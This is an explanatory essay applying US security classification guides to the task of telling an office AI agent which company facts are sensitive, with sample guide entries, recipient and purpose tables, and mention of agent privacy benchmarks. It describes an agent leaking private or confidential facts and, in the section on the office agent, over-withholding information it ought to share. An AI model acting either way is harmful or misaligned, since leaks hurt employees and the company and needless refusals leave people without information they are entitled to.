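# What Security Classification Guides Can Teach About Telling AI Agents Which Information Is Sensitive

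## How classification guides work, and the matching task for an AI agent

A security classification guide is an official list of specific items of information that states whether each item needs protection, at what level, why and for how long. Governments write these guides because only a few officials have the authority to decide what is secret, but many people write documents that contain secrets. For example, an engineer drafting a test report on a new radar can look up whether the radar's range is secret, because an official with that authority has already decided.

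An organisation that gives an AI agent access to its files and messages faces much the same task. A few people are entitled to decide which facts may go to whom, and the agent then writes thousands of messages in which those facts may appear. The agent's equivalent of a classification guide is a sensitivity guide, which lists specific items, one per entry, with the decision already made for each. Governments have used such lists for several decades, with some discouraging results, and the experience of the United States is the best documented.

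### Three levels and two kinds of decision

The present American rules date from December 2009. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels of classification based on the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security, meaning the country's national defence or foreign relations. The threshold is damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order defines damage but not "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so only these undefined terms distinguish the levels. At every level, the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

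President Obama's order is still in force. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules for all three levels. No president appears to have amended it. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) puts "as amended" after the title of an older order on contractors but not after this one, which is indirect but fairly good evidence. Reform has still been under discussion for years. National Security Council staff opened a review of the system in June 2022, but ISOO reported that the work done in 2024 produced no new policies. President Donald Trump later ordered agencies to review what they classify. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of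 agency records* discusses his order and treats Obama's as the current one. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created, also made structural reform a main subject of its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The rules could change quickly, because a president can replace an executive order by signing another.

Original classification is the first decision that an item of information needs protection. Only an original classification authority may make it, meaning the President, the Vice President, an agency head, an official the President designates or an official with a written delegation. Obama's order sets four conditions for the decision: the person deciding must hold this authority; the government must own or control the information or have had it produced; the information must belong to one of eight categories, such as military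 plans or intelligence sources; and the official must expect its disclosure to cause damage that they can describe. The official also sets a date or event at which protection ends.

Derivative classification applies that decision to new text. Under Obama's order, a person classifies derivatively by quoting or restating classified information in a new document and marking the document to match the source. Photocopying a classified document does not count. People who classify derivatively do not need original classification authority, but they must respect the original decision and carry its markings forward.

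The guide connects original classification to derivative classification. DoD's manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires every original decision to go into a guide, which the responsible official must approve in writing. An official who doesn't have time to update the guide first may record the decision in a memorandum, but must move it into a guide within a year. The purpose is "proper and uniform" derivative classification, so that two people who write about the same item on different days mark it the same way.

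In the radar example, an official decides that the maximum range is Secret, because an adversary who knew the range could stay outside it, and records the decision in the guide. The engineer doesn't state the maximum range in the draft, but writes that on the last day of trials the radar picked up an aircraft at a certain distance and lost it a kilometre further out. The engineer has to notice that this sentence reveals the range and mark the sentence Secret. This takes skill, but the engineer doesn't have to decide whether the range should be secret.

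### Who decides and who applies

Derivative classification decisions far outnumber original ones. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Defense Department, reported that 1,059 officials there could classify originally in 2004. More than 1.8 million personnel held security clearances and so could potentially classify derivatively, or about 1,700 people for each of those officials. The department estimated that it made 63.8 million classification decisions in fiscal years 2000 to 2004, and that under 1% of them were original.

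GAO called the accuracy of the department's estimates questionable. Parts of the department disagreed about what kinds of information to count, which lower units to include and when to count, and their practice changed from year to year. Figures for the whole government show a similar pattern, though. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* gives 4,007 original classification authorities and 351,150 original decisions for that fiscal year. For fiscal year 2016, Price (2017), in *National Archives*, relayed a count of 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or roughly 1,400 derivative decisions per original one. Even if these counts were wrong by a factor of ten, derivative decisions would still far outnumber original ones.

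The number of officials with original classification authority has also shrunk. In fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of this authority: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. In ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), the office's previous director cited a similarly small number of Confidential delegations to argue for abolishing that level. The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials with authority at a higher level can also classify at the lower ones.

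GAO points out that every derivative decision rests on an original one. This saves work, but if an entry in the guide is wrong, staff who follow it faithfully will repeat the mistake in every document that involves the item.

### Information that is protected but not classified

Releasing much of the information a government protects would cause no describable damage to national security. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Typical examples are personal data, companies' business secrets and material from police investigations. Each agency had its own labels and rules for such material until a separate executive order created a common programme in 2010. ISOO blames those differences for inconsistent markings and obstacles to legitimate sharing.

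The common programme has gone slowly. Agencies had until the end of 2020 to issue their policies, but only half had done so by the end of fiscal year 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave December 2029 as its own target. ISOO's previous director wrote that the programme's complexity "has crippled its implementation". ISOO later also cited the pandemic and the June 2022 review, which was to consider revising or replacing the 2010 order and led many agencies to pause or slow their work. The programme is still active, however. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, described nearly complete regulations that will require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours.

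This programme is closer to a company's situation than the Secret and Top Secret levels are. It starts from an existing legal duty, whereas classification starts from an official's forecast of the damage disclosure would cause, and many such duties already apply to a company's personnel files and contracts.

### The bodies that check

Most of what outsiders know about how guides work in practice comes from auditors. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), established in 1978 and now part of the National Archives, issues binding directives to agencies, inspects them, reads samples of their guides line by line and reports to the President every year. Its director put the staff at about 20 in 2023, and in fiscal year 2024 it carried out five inspections and examined nine guides. It does not choose the agencies at random, so its findings can only suggest what other guides are like.

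The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviews classification when a committee asks it to. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of individual departments, have had a role since 2010, when Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act and directed them to evaluate how their own departments classify information. Over-classification means protecting information that does not meet the standard, or protecting information at too high a level or for too long. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that the act came less than a year after Obama's order, and suggests that Congress might examine how agencies carry out the two together.

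### The office agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools, such as searching a folder, opening a file or sending an email. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent at a company with a few hundred employees might have access to email, personnel files and contracts. It could answer staff questions, draft replies to customers and suppliers, prepare summaries for meetings and send some messages that nobody reads first. Nearly everything it writes would restate or paraphrase something it has read, so its ordinary work has the form of derivative classification, whether or not anyone has made the original decisions about what is sensitive.

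Suppose the company's only instruction is "do not share confidential information". A supplier writes to ask why a delivery schedule has slipped. In the files, the agent finds that the project's manager is away for surgery, that the directors are thinking of dropping the product, and that the warehouse is moving in March. The government uses Confidential as the name of a classification level, with a damage test and a responsible official, but the company's instruction doesn't define the word. The agent therefore has to identify which items might be confidential, estimate what harm each could do if the supplier knew it, and decide whether to mention it.

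Those are the steps of original classification. The agent repeats them from scratch for each message, and unless someone has arranged for a record, nothing keeps its answers consistent from one day to the next. It can leak information, by disclosing it to someone who should not have received it, or over-withhold, by refusing to share or omitting information it should have shared. Over-withholding occurs, for example, when the supplier gets a polite reply with no explanation and plans the next shipment for the wrong address.

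A government employee in this position would refer the decision to someone else. Under Obama's order, a person without original classification authority who produces information that seems to need classification must send it to the agency that has that authority and protect it in the meantime. The agency then has 30 days to decide. An agent that answers email cannot wait a month, but it can leave the item out and ask the guide owner, the person entitled to decide what the guide says. In government, that is the official with original classification authority, while in the company it might be the head of personnel for personnel files and the chief lawyer for contracts.

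Once the guide owner has decided what is sensitive, the agent has a narrower question to answer. Suppose an entry restricts the reason for an employee's absence to the personnel office and the employee's own manager, but allows the fact of the absence and the return date to be shared with anyone who works with that employee. The agent then only has to judge whether the sentence it is about to send reveals the reason. It may still get this wrong, as the engineer may with the radar, but the company has already decided who may know the reason, which was its decision to make.

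Having a guide does not guarantee this. Three of the nine guides that ISOO examined in fiscal year 2024 lacked specific reasons or were "insufficiently authoritative", so they left the reader to decide. An entry that told the office agent to protect "sensitive personnel matters" would have the same fault, because it would only repeat the bare instruction in a table.

A capable model can recognise some sensitive information without a guide. Its training text is full of examples of what people keep to themselves, so it hardly needs to be told that surgery is a private matter. But it cannot learn from public text that this particular company publishes its price list, that the warehouse move is common knowledge in the trade, or that only four directors know about the product decision. These are facts about the company and about what its managers have decided, so someone has to write them down.

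### Where the comparison gives out

Most of the lessons that classification offers for AI agents are inferred from how people classify information. GAO and ISOO studied officials, documents and training records. A language model may not misapply a vague guide in the same way or as often as people do, so where direct tests of models exist, they should count for more than the analogy.

The classification system also relies on trained people who can be punished for breaking the rules. Derivative classifiers must take training at least every two years, and those who miss it are supposed to lose their authority until they complete it. Anyone who knowingly, wilfully or negligently discloses classified information, or classifies information against the rules, may face a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or loss of access. Enforcement is looser in practice. Among the agencies whose training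 ISOO reviewed in fiscal year 2024, it found only one that was actively removing untrained people from classified systems. Still, the penalties exist, and each derivative classifier's name or identifier goes on the document. An AI model has no salary or career to lose. Its owner can withdraw its access or rewrite its instructions, but there is little reason to assume that this prospect deters a model as the threat of dismissal deters a clerk. A company will therefore need some other control where classification practice relies on personal responsibility, such as a technical limit on what the agent can open or a person who reads its messages before they go out.

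The three levels rank one kind of harm, damage to national security. The office agent deals with many kinds, which fall on different people. A leaked diagnosis hurts an employee, a leaked price weakens the company in a negotiation, and a leaked contract term may break a promise to another firm. It is not at all clear that one set of levels could rank them all. The company is also not always the only party with a claim to the information. The order applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas much of a personnel file concerns somebody who may have legal rights over it.

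The two settings differ most in who receives the information. Under Obama's order, a person may have access to classified information only if an official has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the specific information for a lawful government function, a condition known as "need to know". Readers who meet these conditions have a good deal in common, and they can learn most of what they need from a marking on a page. The office agent may write to a colleague, a job applicant, a customer and a supplier within the same hour, none of whom holds a clearance. A classification level cannot express that an employee's salary may properly be shared with that employee and the payroll clerk but not with the person at the next desk.

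Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is better suited to such cases. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. A flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles. Changing any one of them can make a proper flow improper. The manager who is away for surgery told the personnel office about it, in confidence, to arrange sick pay. If the agent repeats the fact to the supplier, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender and the recipient change and the condition of confidence no longer holds. A classification level covers the type of information and the rules on access cover the recipient, but neither covers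 the subject. A company that copied the government's format exactly would therefore leave out the rule that employees may see their own files.

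## Deciding what to protect and writing it down as entries

DoD's manual on classification guides, in force since January 2025, divides the work into thirteen steps. Writing the guide is the eleventh, because each entry records a decision that someone has to make first. A company that wants a sensitivity guide for its office agent can follow the same order. The company will probably start from a sentence such as "keep confidential business information private".

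### Describing the damage

Officials can make an original classification decision, and write an entry for it, only if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. DoD expects them to be able to put that description in writing, for example when someone challenges the classification, a member of the public requests the document, or the matter comes up in court.

Obama's order leaves "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage undefined, but a table in DoD's manual partly defines them. Information is Confidential if disclosure could stop an organisation from performing one or more of its primary functions, Secret if it could stop a significant proportion of them, and Top Secret if the loss of capability would be catastrophic. The table adds examples, such as disrupted foreign relations for Secret and loss of life for Top Secret. "A significant proportion" is still vague, but the table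 at least makes officials think about which functions they are worried about.

Even with such help, the test is hard to apply. In *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the 1993 textbook *Security Classification of Information*, Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, calls damage the most difficult of the requirements to establish. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps the book online. Lauren Harper is more critical in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026. Harper calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and most classification decisions subjective, and notes that the State Department often clears a document that the CIA then insists on keeping secret. The test is still useful because it makes one official commit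 to a statement that others can dispute, even though it doesn't make them agree.

A company can usually describe its harms more concretely. The office agent found three facts when the supplier asked about the late delivery. If the supplier learns that the warehouse is moving in March, it sends its lorries to the right place, and nobody can describe any damage. If it learns that the directors may drop the product, it might ask for payment in advance, and the people who make the product might hear the news from a lorry driver. If it learns about the surgery, the project's manager has lost control of a private matter, even if nothing else follows. So only the product decision and the surgery need protection.

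### What people already know

Before classifying technical information, DoD's writers are supposed to find out what is already published at home and abroad, what specialists know but have not published, and how much foreigners know about unpublished American work. They also ask whether classification could protect the information effectively, and for how long. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Appendix G Security Classification Guide Preparation* illustrates this reasoning with an old sample guide for an imaginary missile. The guide leaves unclassified the fact that radar-homing missiles threaten the system, because everyone knows that such missiles can attack anything that gives off a radar signal.

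For a company, this means reading its own website, press releases and published accounts before writing any entries. If the guide protects a list price that the website displays, the agent will look foolish, and staff who notice will trust the other entries less. Rumour is different from publication. Under Obama's order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, and a company has reason to follow the same rule. If a trade newspaper guesses the name of an acquisition target, the agent still shouldn't confirm it, because that would reveal that the guess was right.

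DoD also requires officials to check a central index of guides to see whether another authority has already classified the item. The company's equivalent is to check its contracts and legal duties. If a customer's contract makes the price confidential, the head of sales can't declare it open, even if sharing it seems harmless.

Obama's order bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection. A company can't adopt the whole list, because it routinely keeps prices from its competitors, and sparing an employee embarrassment is a decent reason to keep a diagnosis private. But the ban on hiding errors is worth keeping. Suppose the delivery was delayed because the sales department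 typed the wrong date, and the only harm the head of sales can identify is that people would learn of the mistake. An entry protecting that fact would make the agent hide the mistake in every message about the order, probably more reliably than any employee would.

### When there is doubt

Often the guide owner can imagine some damage but isn't sure it would happen. Under both Obama's order and DoD's manual, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify an item must leave it unclassified. If the official doubts only the level, the order requires the lower one.

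Presidents have repeatedly changed the rule for what classifiers should do when in doubt. Kosar (2009), in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, a history written for Congress, says that President Reagan's 1982 order told them to err on the side of secrecy. President Clinton reversed the rule in 1995, President George W. Bush deleted Clinton's version in 2003, and President Obama restored it in 2009. Kosar also notes that Clinton's rule applied to "significant" doubt, which his order did not define.

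The same default may not suit an agent. If it wrongly sends a supplier the name of an acquisition target, nobody can make the supplier forget it, whereas if it wrongly refuses, it can usually send the answer the next day. Let p be the probability that an item needs protection, L the harm from leaking it if it does, and W the harm from withholding it if it doesn't. Withholding has the lower expected harm when p × L > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p > W / (L + W). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the agent should withhold whenever protection is more likely than not. If a leak is twenty times as harmful as a needless delay, it should withhold whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

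In the FAS chapter *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, Quist uses standards from the law of evidence to reach a similar pattern. Quist would let a classifier release information crucial to national security only if it is certain beyond a reasonable doubt that the information would not help an adversary. If the information is very important but not crucial, the benefits of release must outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt, or just clearly outweigh them if it has major scientific or commercial uses. In ordinary cases the presumption favors release, and the classifier can keep information secret only if the risks outweigh the benefits. If the information matters to public debate, the risks must clearly outweigh the benefits. A company could similarly set a stricter default for medical information than for delivery schedules.

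There are good arguments on the other side. Some refusals can't be undone, because the bid deadline has passed or the lorry has left. A recipient who doesn't know that the agent left something out won't ask for it. Small problems also add up. If the agent writes a thousand messages a week and stops to ask about one in twenty, the guide owners get fifty questions, and before long they will be approving them unread. However, part of the government's case for openness doesn't apply to companies. Obama's order starts from the principle that the American people should know what their government does, and a company has no similar duty to its suppliers.

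The rule that doubtful information stays unclassified is meant for the official who makes the original decision. An employee without that authority must instead protect the item and refer it for a decision. Under DoD's manual, unsure users likewise go to the office that manages classification. Quist noticed the same division in Reagan's order, which required people to safeguard doubtful information until an original classification authority had decided. This didn't help the authority, who had nobody to wait for. Quist thought that an authority in doubt should leave the information unclassified, since it starts out that way and whoever wants to change its status should have to justify the change.

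For the office agent, the person who changes things is whoever presses send. So the guide owner should leave an item unrestricted if they can't think of any likely damage from sharing it, and the agent should hold back any item it can't place and ask about it. The agent should also tell the recipient that an answer is coming, unless saying so would reveal the secret. These two defaults work together only if the agent can distinguish items the owner decided to leave unrestricted from items the owner never considered. It can't do that with a guide that lists only secrets.

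### The parts of an entry

DoD's format is a table with a row for each item of information. The columns give the item, its classification level, the reason for classifying it, the date or event that ends the classification, any limits on who may receive it, a category if the item is controlled but unclassified, and remarks. Three short explanatory statements appear under each classified row.

Most of the difficulty is in describing the item. DoD warns that without enough detail, derivative classifiers will end up "making their own interpretations", which may protect too much or too little. Quist's overview chapter, FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, gives examples. A guide may state that an aircraft's operating speed is classified without giving the speed, so an engineer who has a figure can't tell whether it is the classified speed. Worse, a guide may classify "significant advances"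 in a technology without indicating what counts as significant. The entry "confidential business information" is vague in the same way.

A guide that describes sensitive information precisely can itself reveal that information. Quist observes that managers like unclassified guides because they are easy to hand out, but that a precise guide to a technical subject usually has to be classified. The U.S. Army advised putting the secret details in a separate supplement. A company has the same problem if its sensitivity guide names the firm it hopes to buy, because anyone who obtains the guide learns the name.

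Each item gets exactly one level. DoD forbids ranges such as "U-S", meaning anywhere from Unclassified to Secret, and also the phrase "at a minimum". A range leaves the decision to the reader, who could choose Unclassified, Confidential or Secret and still be following the guide. If an item deserves different levels in different circumstances, the guide's writer must list each version separately, so that readers know how much they can say. In the U.S. Army's example of an imaginary missile, the missile's maximum range is Secret, but the statement that the range is "in excess of 10 km" is unclassified. Similarly, the fact that the missile is hardened against nuclear effects is unclassified, but the hardening techniques are Secret.

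Those examples also show why DoD requires guides to list what is not classified. In the late 1940s, scientists had trouble finding out what they could safely publish about atomic energy, because American law treats such information as secret from the moment it exists. Quist quotes a book of the period that urged the Atomic Energy Commission to publish detailed lists of what was not restricted, to relieve scientists of an "intolerable fear". An agent has the same gap in its knowledge, and an entry marked open is the only part of the guide that can fill it. Under the Army's sample guide, an unclassified item still needs approval before publication. Similarly, an open entry removes one objection to sharing a fact but doesn't oblige the agent to bring it up.

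The reason column can be brief, but Quist argues that if nobody can express a reason, or can give only a vague one, the information probably shouldn't be classified. In 1970 the Defense Department listed the lack of specific reasons as one of three major causes of over-classification. Later that decade, the Department of Energy began rewriting its guides on nuclear weapons after reviewers made numerous errors while declassifying several million documents. The new guides tried to explain why each item was secret. This is evidence that officials blamed the errors on missing explanations, but it doesn't show that adding explanations reduced them.

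The end date may be a calendar date or an event that anyone can verify. If it is an event, DoD also requires a date no more than 25 years away, in case the event never happens, and the classification ends at whichever comes first. The level does not affect the date, so a Top Secret classification may end in a week. In the Army's sample, the date of a test firing is Confidential until the day of the test.

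DoD wants every classified item to have three explanatory statements, labelled "Value", "Damage" and "Unclassified". "Value" explains what the secrecy protects, "Damage" describes what disclosure would do, and "Unclassified" gives the user a way to address the subject without revealing the secret. In one of the manual's examples, the item is information that reveals classified aspects of an intelligence agency's relationships. The value is that secrecy protects the relationships, the damage is that exposure could jeopardise them, and the unclassified version is that the agency has both classified and unclassified relationships. That last statement is bland, but a writer can use it as it is. If no safe wording exists, the guide puts "N/A" in its place, meaning the writer should avoid the subject.

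The "Unclassified" statement may be the most useful part of the format for an agent. An agent given only a prohibition has to either refuse or invent a tactful paraphrase, and the paraphrase is where a leak is likely to happen. "Value" and "Damage" help the agent judge sentences that the entry's author didn't foresee. An agent that knows the company is protecting a negotiating position has some basis for seeing that "we expect to have a factory in Leeds by the summer" might be a problem.

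### Six entries for the office agent

The company can now replace its instruction about confidential business information with the entries below. They use three levels, based on how widely a fact may be shared, instead of the government's levels. Open facts may go to anyone. Working facts may go to people inside or outside the company who need them to do business with it. Restricted facts may go only to recipients named in the full entry.

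| Item | Level | Reason | Ends | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a particular company is a possible acquisition | Restricted | Negotiating position; confidentiality agreement | On announcement of the purchase, or on 31 December 2028 if sooner | Includes any description that identifies the company |
| The fact that the company makes acquisitions | Open | Already in the annual report | No end date | Completed and announced purchases are open too |
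| The medical reason for an employee's absence | Restricted | Employee's privacy; legal duty | No end date | Includes hints such as "in hospital" or "recovering" |
| The dates of a current or planned absence | Working | Colleagues and business contacts need to plan | On the employee's return | Say "away until 14 March" and give no cause |
| The price in a customer's contract | Restricted | Negotiating position; terms of the contract | Two years after the contract ends | Includes discounts and any figure that reveals the price |
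| The list price | Open | Already on the website | When a new list replaces it | Do not say whether a particular customer pays it |

The entries come in pairs, each with a protected fact and a related fact that the agent may share. An instruction to protect "acquisitions", "absences" or "prices" would have covered both. The boundary still needs care because some customers pay the list price, which makes the open and restricted figures the same number. The agent may quote that number to anybody but may not reveal that a particular customer pays it.

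End dates fit less neatly here than they do in government. Officials mostly expect secrets to become less sensitive over time, and DoD describes an increase in sensitivity as rare. But an employee's diagnosis may be as private in thirty years as it is today. The nearest government parallel is the identity of a human intelligence source, which officials may protect for longer than the usual 25 years. The dates of an absence become more sensitive once it is over. While the employee is away, other people need to know when they will be back. Afterwards nobody does, and a prospective employer would love to see a list of someone's past absences. So the "Ends" column in that row marks when a permission ends, and records of past absences need their own Restricted entry.

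### The acquisition entry in full

The shortened version of the acquisition entry is enough for a person who already knows the business. The agent needs the rest.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Item | The fact that a particular company is, or has been, a possible acquisition, including any description from which a reader could identify it |
| Level | Restricted |
| Reason | Negotiating position; confidentiality agreement with the target |
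| Ends | When the company announces the purchase, or on 31 December 2028, whichever comes first |
| Owner | The finance director |
| Recipients | People on the finance director's deal list |
| Remarks | Covers approaches that failed. If the target is also a customer or supplier, the agent may name it when writing about that business. Press rumours do not change the level. |
| Value | Secrecy lets the company agree a price before other bidders know of its interest. |
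| Damage | A rival could bid, the seller could ask for more, and the target's staff could start to leave. The company would also break its confidentiality agreement. |
| Unprotected wording | "The company considers acquisitions from time to time and does not comment on particular companies." Use this for every company that anyone asks about. |

The company needs to protect the connection between the target's name and a possible purchase. The name itself isn't secret, so "the target's name" would be the wrong way to write the item. DoD draws the same distinction for hardware, where an ordinary commercial circuit can't be classified but the fact that a particular weapon uses it sometimes can be. If the target already buys from the company, an agent told to protect the name might suddenly refuse to mention it in an email about an unpaid invoice, which is odd enough to make people wonder why.

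The unprotected wording works only if the agent uses it every time. If an employee asks about five companies and the agent answers "no" to four and "no comment" to the fifth, it has revealed the target. Governments have long handled this problem by refusing to confirm or deny. Kosar notes that Clinton's order let agencies do this whenever the existence of the information was itself classified. For the agent, that means giving the same reply about every company, including those nobody has thought of buying.

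The entry also leaves out the name itself, which stays on the deal list. This follows the Army's practice of moving secrets to a supplement, and it means that a leaked guide would reveal only that the company keeps such a list. But an agent without access to the list may not recognise the target. The finance director should choose between these two risks deliberately.

### What no list can cover

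The six entries that replaced one sentence still cover very little of what the company knows. They leave out redundancies, lawsuits, passwords and the chairman's divorce. Each new entry will suggest two more, as the dates of absence did. The Army's sample guide for a single imaginary missile has items numbered up to 66, many with several parts, and notes numbered up to 35, even though most of its technical sections contain only a sampling of topics. DoD's manual has a checklist of just over a hundred kinds of information to consider for a weapon or an operation, from accuracy to test schedules, and those are only prompts for finding items.

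So the objection that no list is complete is correct. FAS's *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information*, a commentary on the manual's 2013 edition, quotes the manual's statement that "judgment must be applied in all cases". The commentary also makes the more damaging point that Pentagon practice did not match the manual. That edition advised against classifying intelligence budgets in general, yet the department kept nearly all of those figures secret. The 2025 edition still has the advice, but a few paragraphs later it lists budgets among the things that intelligence officials normally consider classified. A reader could reconcile the two passages with some effort, but a guide is meant to spare readers that effort.

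A company still has reason to prefer a list to a general instruction, because a short list of the facts that come up most often will settle most of the agent's daily questions. It won't settle the unusual ones. For those, DoD offers three categories, called framing components, that help people recognise intelligence likely to need protection. The source is where the information came from, the method is how someone collected it or turned it into intelligence, and the mission is why they wanted it. For example, a report that a foreign port is busy may be harmless unless it also reveals that the information came from a harbour clerk.

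The categories translate fairly well to an office. For source, the agent asks whether somebody told the company this fact in confidence, as the manager did with the surgery. For method, it asks whether a sentence reveals how the company does something that others would like to copy or evade, such as setting discounts or detecting false expense claims. For mission, it asks whether the sentence reveals something the company intends to do and hasn't announced. Suppose a temp agency asks how many workers the company will need in June, and the agent finds an email about closing the night shift. The guide has no entry on redundancies, but the plan is unannounced, which is enough to make the agent stop before mentioning it to the agency.

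Fitting a category is not enough to make the plan Restricted. DoD presents the categories as a way to find items that may warrant protection, and each item must still pass the damage test. An agent that treated the categories as entries would withhold nearly everything, because every fact in a company's files came from somewhere and serves some purpose. The manual similarly notes that nobody can produce intelligence without a source, a method and a mission, but that people can often convey it without revealing any of the three. The agent should try to do the same before it refuses a request. It can tell the temp agency that the June figures aren't ready yet, if that is true. It can also ask the head of personnel what it may say about the night shift, and the answer becomes the guide's next entry.

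## Saying who may receive the information, and for what purpose

So far, only one of the three Restricted entries in the company's guide, the one about acquisitions, lists who may receive the information. The other two don't, so the agent can't tell an employee what the company has recorded about their own operation, or put a customer's price on that customer's invoice. Changing the level wouldn't help, because the customer has to see the price but a rival never should.

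### Need-to-know and dissemination controls

Governments have the same problem, and they don't rely on levels alone. Under Obama's order, someone with a clearance for Secret information may read a Secret document only if they also need to know what is in it, but the order doesn't specify who judges this. An older definition, in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), gives the decision to an authorised holder, meaning somebody who already has the information. So the engineer can look up the classification level of the radar's range, but has to decide personally whether a colleague who asks for the range needs to know it.

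That works well enough when the two people know each other's jobs. An office agent has access to nearly everything but has little information about why people ask for it. If the company only told the agent to apply need-to-know, the agent would be making the owner's decision again for each message.

Guides give some help in specifying who may receive information. DoD requires each table in a guide to show "with whom it may be shared", using a column of standard markings called dissemination controls. An official with original classification authority must sign any change to these controls, as with a change of classification level. These requirements go further than Obama's order, which defines a guide only by its items, levels and durations.

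The controls for unclassified information are easier to copy. The National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists ten. Some restrict access by employer, such as "FED ONLY", which limits it to federal employees and the military, and "NOCON", which excludes contractors. Others restrict access by nationality. "DL ONLY" limits the information to people and organisations on an attached list, and "DISPLAY ONLY" lets a foreign recipient see it but not keep a copy. Two protect lawyers' communications and work. Without a control, anyone with a lawful government purpose may generally receive the information if the law protecting it allows. Only the agency that designated the information may add or approve a control, and the National Archives warns against restricting access unnecessarily.

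Ten is a manageable number. Before the common programme, agencies used more than 100 different markings, which caused "inefficiency and confusion", according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016). A company that invents a new recipient label for every entry will create the same problems.

These controls mostly leave out purpose. Contractors may receive information marked "FEDCON" only to carry out their contract, but none of the other controls has a condition that specific, and DoD's table has no column for purpose. A payroll clerk may look up a colleague's salary to pay it but not out of curiosity, and a label that names only payroll clerks as recipients permits both. None of the ten controls allows a person to receive information because it is about them.

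Lists of names also go out of date when people change jobs. Obama's order requires agencies to update their regular distribution lists at least once a year and recipients to report changes in their status. If the change goes unreported, a former payroll clerk could keep receiving salary data for up to a year. The agent can do better by checking the staff directory every time it sends something.

### Recipients and purposes for two entries

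The company can use the five parameters of contextual integrity to describe the proper flows for its two unfinished entries.

| Parameter | Medical reason for an absence | Price in a customer's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, working for the personnel office | The agent, working for sales or accounts |
| Recipient | The employee, the personnel office, the employee's own manager | The customer's buyer, the account manager, accounts staff, the auditor |
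| Subject | The employee | The customer and the company |
| Type | The diagnosis, the treatment and anything that hints at them | The price, any discount and any figure that reveals them |
| Conditions | In confidence, to arrange sick pay and the return to work | Under the contract's confidentiality clause, for business under that contract |

The agent sending the information can open files that the person it is working for can't. If a colleague on the delayed project asks it to summarise everything about the delay, the summary could give that colleague information from the personnel file, which they have no right to see. The agent should therefore use the colleague's permissions rather than its own.

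Purpose is one of the conditions, but it should have its own field in the guide because it is the one people most often leave unstated. Each row below is a permission. A recipient not listed for an item gets only the wording in that item's last row.

| Item | Recipient | Purpose | What the agent may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reason | The employee | Any | The reason as the company recorded it |
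| Medical reason | Personnel staff handling the absence | Sick pay and legal duties | The reason and the doctor's note |
| Medical reason | The employee's own manager | Planning the return to work | The reason, without the doctor's note |
| Medical reason | Anyone the employee has agreed to tell | Whatever the employee agreed to | Only what the employee agreed to |
| Medical reason | Anyone else who needs to plan | Planning around the absence | "Away until 14 March" |
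| Contract price | The customer's named buyer | Orders, invoices and renewal | That customer's own price |
| Contract price | The account manager | Serving that customer | That customer's price |
| Contract price | Accounts staff | Invoicing that customer | That customer's price |
| Contract price | The outside auditor | The yearly audit | The price and the contract |
| Contract price | Anyone else | Any | The list price, without saying who pays it |

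Suppose the account manager asks for one customer's price so they can offer another customer a lower one. The manager is on the list of recipients for this type of information, so a guide that didn't specify purposes would let the agent answer. The purpose field requires the agent to refuse.

No row covers the paramedic who arrives when an employee collapses. When there is an imminent threat to life, Obama's order lets an agency head or a designee authorise disclosure to people who would not normally qualify. They must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. The information stays classified, and its originator must be told promptly. A company could give that power to the manager on duty and have the agent alert the manager at once.

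Recipients also include software. Everyone who can open a shared calendar can see the entries the agent adds, and an outside translation service receives any text the agent submits. If the guide lists only job titles, the agent may not treat the calendar or the translation service as a recipient.

### What agents do without a rule

Researchers had begun testing models on such norms by 2024. PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao and colleagues, turned privacy norms into short stories and simulated agent records, then tested models with questions and single actions. ConfAIde, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, used contextual integrity to test whether language models can keep a secret. In October, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whole pieces of work with AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks for agents to carry out in simulated versions of 11 applications and services, including Gmail, Slack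 and a calendar.

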